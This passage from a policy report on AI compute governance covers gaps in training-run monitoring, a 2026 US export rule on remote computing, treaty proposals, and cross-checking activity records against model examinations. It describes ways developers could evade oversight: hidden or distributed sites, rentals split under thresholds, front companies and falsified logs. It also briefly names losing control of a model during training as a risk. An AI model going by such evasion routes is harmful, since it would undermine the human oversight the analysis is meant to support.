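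### Where activity monitoring fails

Hidden sites are the most obvious gap. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could find most facilities with 10,000 chips if nobody tried to hide them. They cannot rule out that a determined state could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. The 30,000-chip run falls within that range.

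Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many sites. Thirty sites with 1,000 chips each could do the work in 96 days if the connections between them did not slow it down, and each would look much like an ordinary commercial building. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this will become possible with little loss of efficiency, so that their plans still work if it does. Those plans therefore require inspectors to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

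Better algorithms make the training runs that monitors must find even smaller. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 in five years. About 940 chips could then train it in 96 days. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement can hold back a fixed level of capability indefinitely. In their view, monitoring can give people time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before similar ones spread.

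The research behind those algorithms is even harder to detect. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Monitoring chips will not stop such ideas from appearing, though a laboratory needs more chips to find out which ones are useful, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models.

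Secrecy limits cooperation on all of this, because a military that uses AI for intelligence work will not want a rival's inspectors or devices in the same building. Harack and colleagues suggest one answer, a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. The developer's own site would record short cryptographic commitments, similar to the hashes of traffic logs. The developer would later bring the matching data to the neutral site, where a program would check it and report only the result. Nobody has yet built such a centre to withstand both governments' hackers.

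Finally, monitoring training does not detect theft of a model. A spy who copies a trillion-parameter model can run it on about a dozen chips without ever starting a training run. Only tracking custody of the weights, or examining a model that turns up later, can reveal the theft. Monitoring only training would leave a gap as serious as monitoring only models would.

### The US rule of November 2026

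The regulation that removed ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights, also created a control on computing activity in section 744.24 of the EAR. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, another embargoed country or Macau. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these places. BIS will decide applications case by case.

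"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

These chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^24 operations in 96 days and would take more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore covers computing far below the scale of a frontier training run, including a facility that would be hard to identify in satellite images. BIS can set the threshold this low because it relies on sellers and data centres to investigate their own customers.

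The licence requirement can also arise after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese company, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the owner, the operator or another party to the change to get a licence. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the new rule considerably narrows, but does not fully overturn, BIS's 2009 position that remote computing is outside the Export Administration Regulations.

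If companies comply, officials learn who wants large amounts of American-designed computing power, from which data centre and on whose behalf. This information is valuable, and they get it before a model exists. They learn much less from the rule about how the computing power is then used. Total processing performance (TPP) measures capacity, so it doesn't distinguish a customer using an old model to answer questions from one training a new model. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network, but the chips that run them can also train language models. A provider that wants to be sure what a customer is doing has to monitor the computing work directly.

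A Chinese company could also try to rent just under 760 chips at each of 40 data centres, or 30,000 in total. BIS anticipated this and counts the combined capacity of "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance work as one. Forty sites working on one training run might well qualify. It is less clear what happens if the sites have different owners and the customer supplies the software that connects them, because the providers might not know about each other. A front company could also hide the customer's identity, as one did for the Chinese military university that bought from Cadence.

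The rule does not cover training inside China on Chinese-made chips, because nobody exports a controlled chip. Data centres in the United States also appear to be largely outside the rule, since a domestic sale is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country. Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, BIS has no specific control on weights that a customer trains abroad on American chips and then sends home.

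### Who favours which mix?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most rely on similar tools. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of where chips are, six use satellites, and only four include proofs of training.

The proposals differ much more on how much training to allow. The draft treaty on superintelligence would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. About 300 chips can do 10^24 operations in 96 days, so satellites would be of little use for detecting prohibited runs. The draft would therefore gather chips into monitored facilities and require registration of groups as small as 16 H100s. It would also restrict research, to stop better algorithms from undoing the limits on chips. Two other proposals, by Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, would prohibit runs above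 10^27 operations and require licences from 10^25. Inspectors could enforce the higher limit with far less intrusion, but it would permit models that the draft treaty would ban as too dangerous.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives each kind of monitoring a different purpose. Developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold would come under oversight, and auditors would then examine their models, information security and management. This fits the evidence well, since compute is a practical way to decide whom to inspect, and tests of the model identify danger better once an inspector knows the model exists.

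Governments have so far chosen controls more for national advantage than for mutual assurance. China's draft mostly controls finished models and know-how as they leave the country. The United States has dropped its control on weights and now focuses on chips and computing power. Each is protecting what it thinks the other lacks, and neither country's measures give the other a right to inspect.

Whether to monitor trained models or their training depends mainly on the risk in question. People worried about criminals misusing released models have good reason to focus on the models themselves, but those worried about a secret race between states, or about losing control of a model during training, need to know about the training.

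### When the two kinds of monitoring confirm each other

Records of activity and examinations of models are most useful together when an inspector can use each to test a prediction based on the other. Suppose a company with 1,000 registered chips announces a model that matches the leading ones. In 96 days, those chips can perform about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If comparable models took 10^26 operations to train, the company may have rented computing power elsewhere, hidden some chips, distilled a competitor's model, copied its weights or found a much better method. The inspector can test for copying by comparing the model's weights with those of other models, and for rented chips by checking cloud providers' records. An inspector who knew only the number of chips or only the model's performance would have no reason to make either check.

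The comparison can also reveal training that the declared model doesn't account for. Suppose meters and logs show that a data centre spent 10^26 operations on training, but its only declared model is the trillion-parameter mixture of experts from the previous section, which took 4.5 × 10^24, less than 5 per cent of the total. Abandoned runs and reinforcement learning could explain much of the difference, but so could a second model. The inspector can then ask to see the checkpoints from the unexplained time.

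Two checks on the same violation can add up. If activity monitoring has a 50 per cent chance of catching a secret run, and artifact monitoring has a separate 40 per cent chance of catching the model when the developer releases it, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70 per cent

If the developer never releases the model, the figure falls back to 50 per cent. A violator can choose where to take the risk, so Baker and colleagues judge a system of checks by its weakest part. Excellent inspections at declared sites do little good if a violator can easily keep a hidden one.

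The calculation also assumes that the two checks can fail independently. If the power readings, the training logs and the hash of the weights all come from the developer's own computers, the developer could falsify them so that they agree, and their agreement would add little to the developer's word. To confirm the developer's account, the inspector needs at least one record that the developer could not have altered, such as a reading from a sealed meter on the power line or a hash handed over before the developer knew which run the inspector would ask about.
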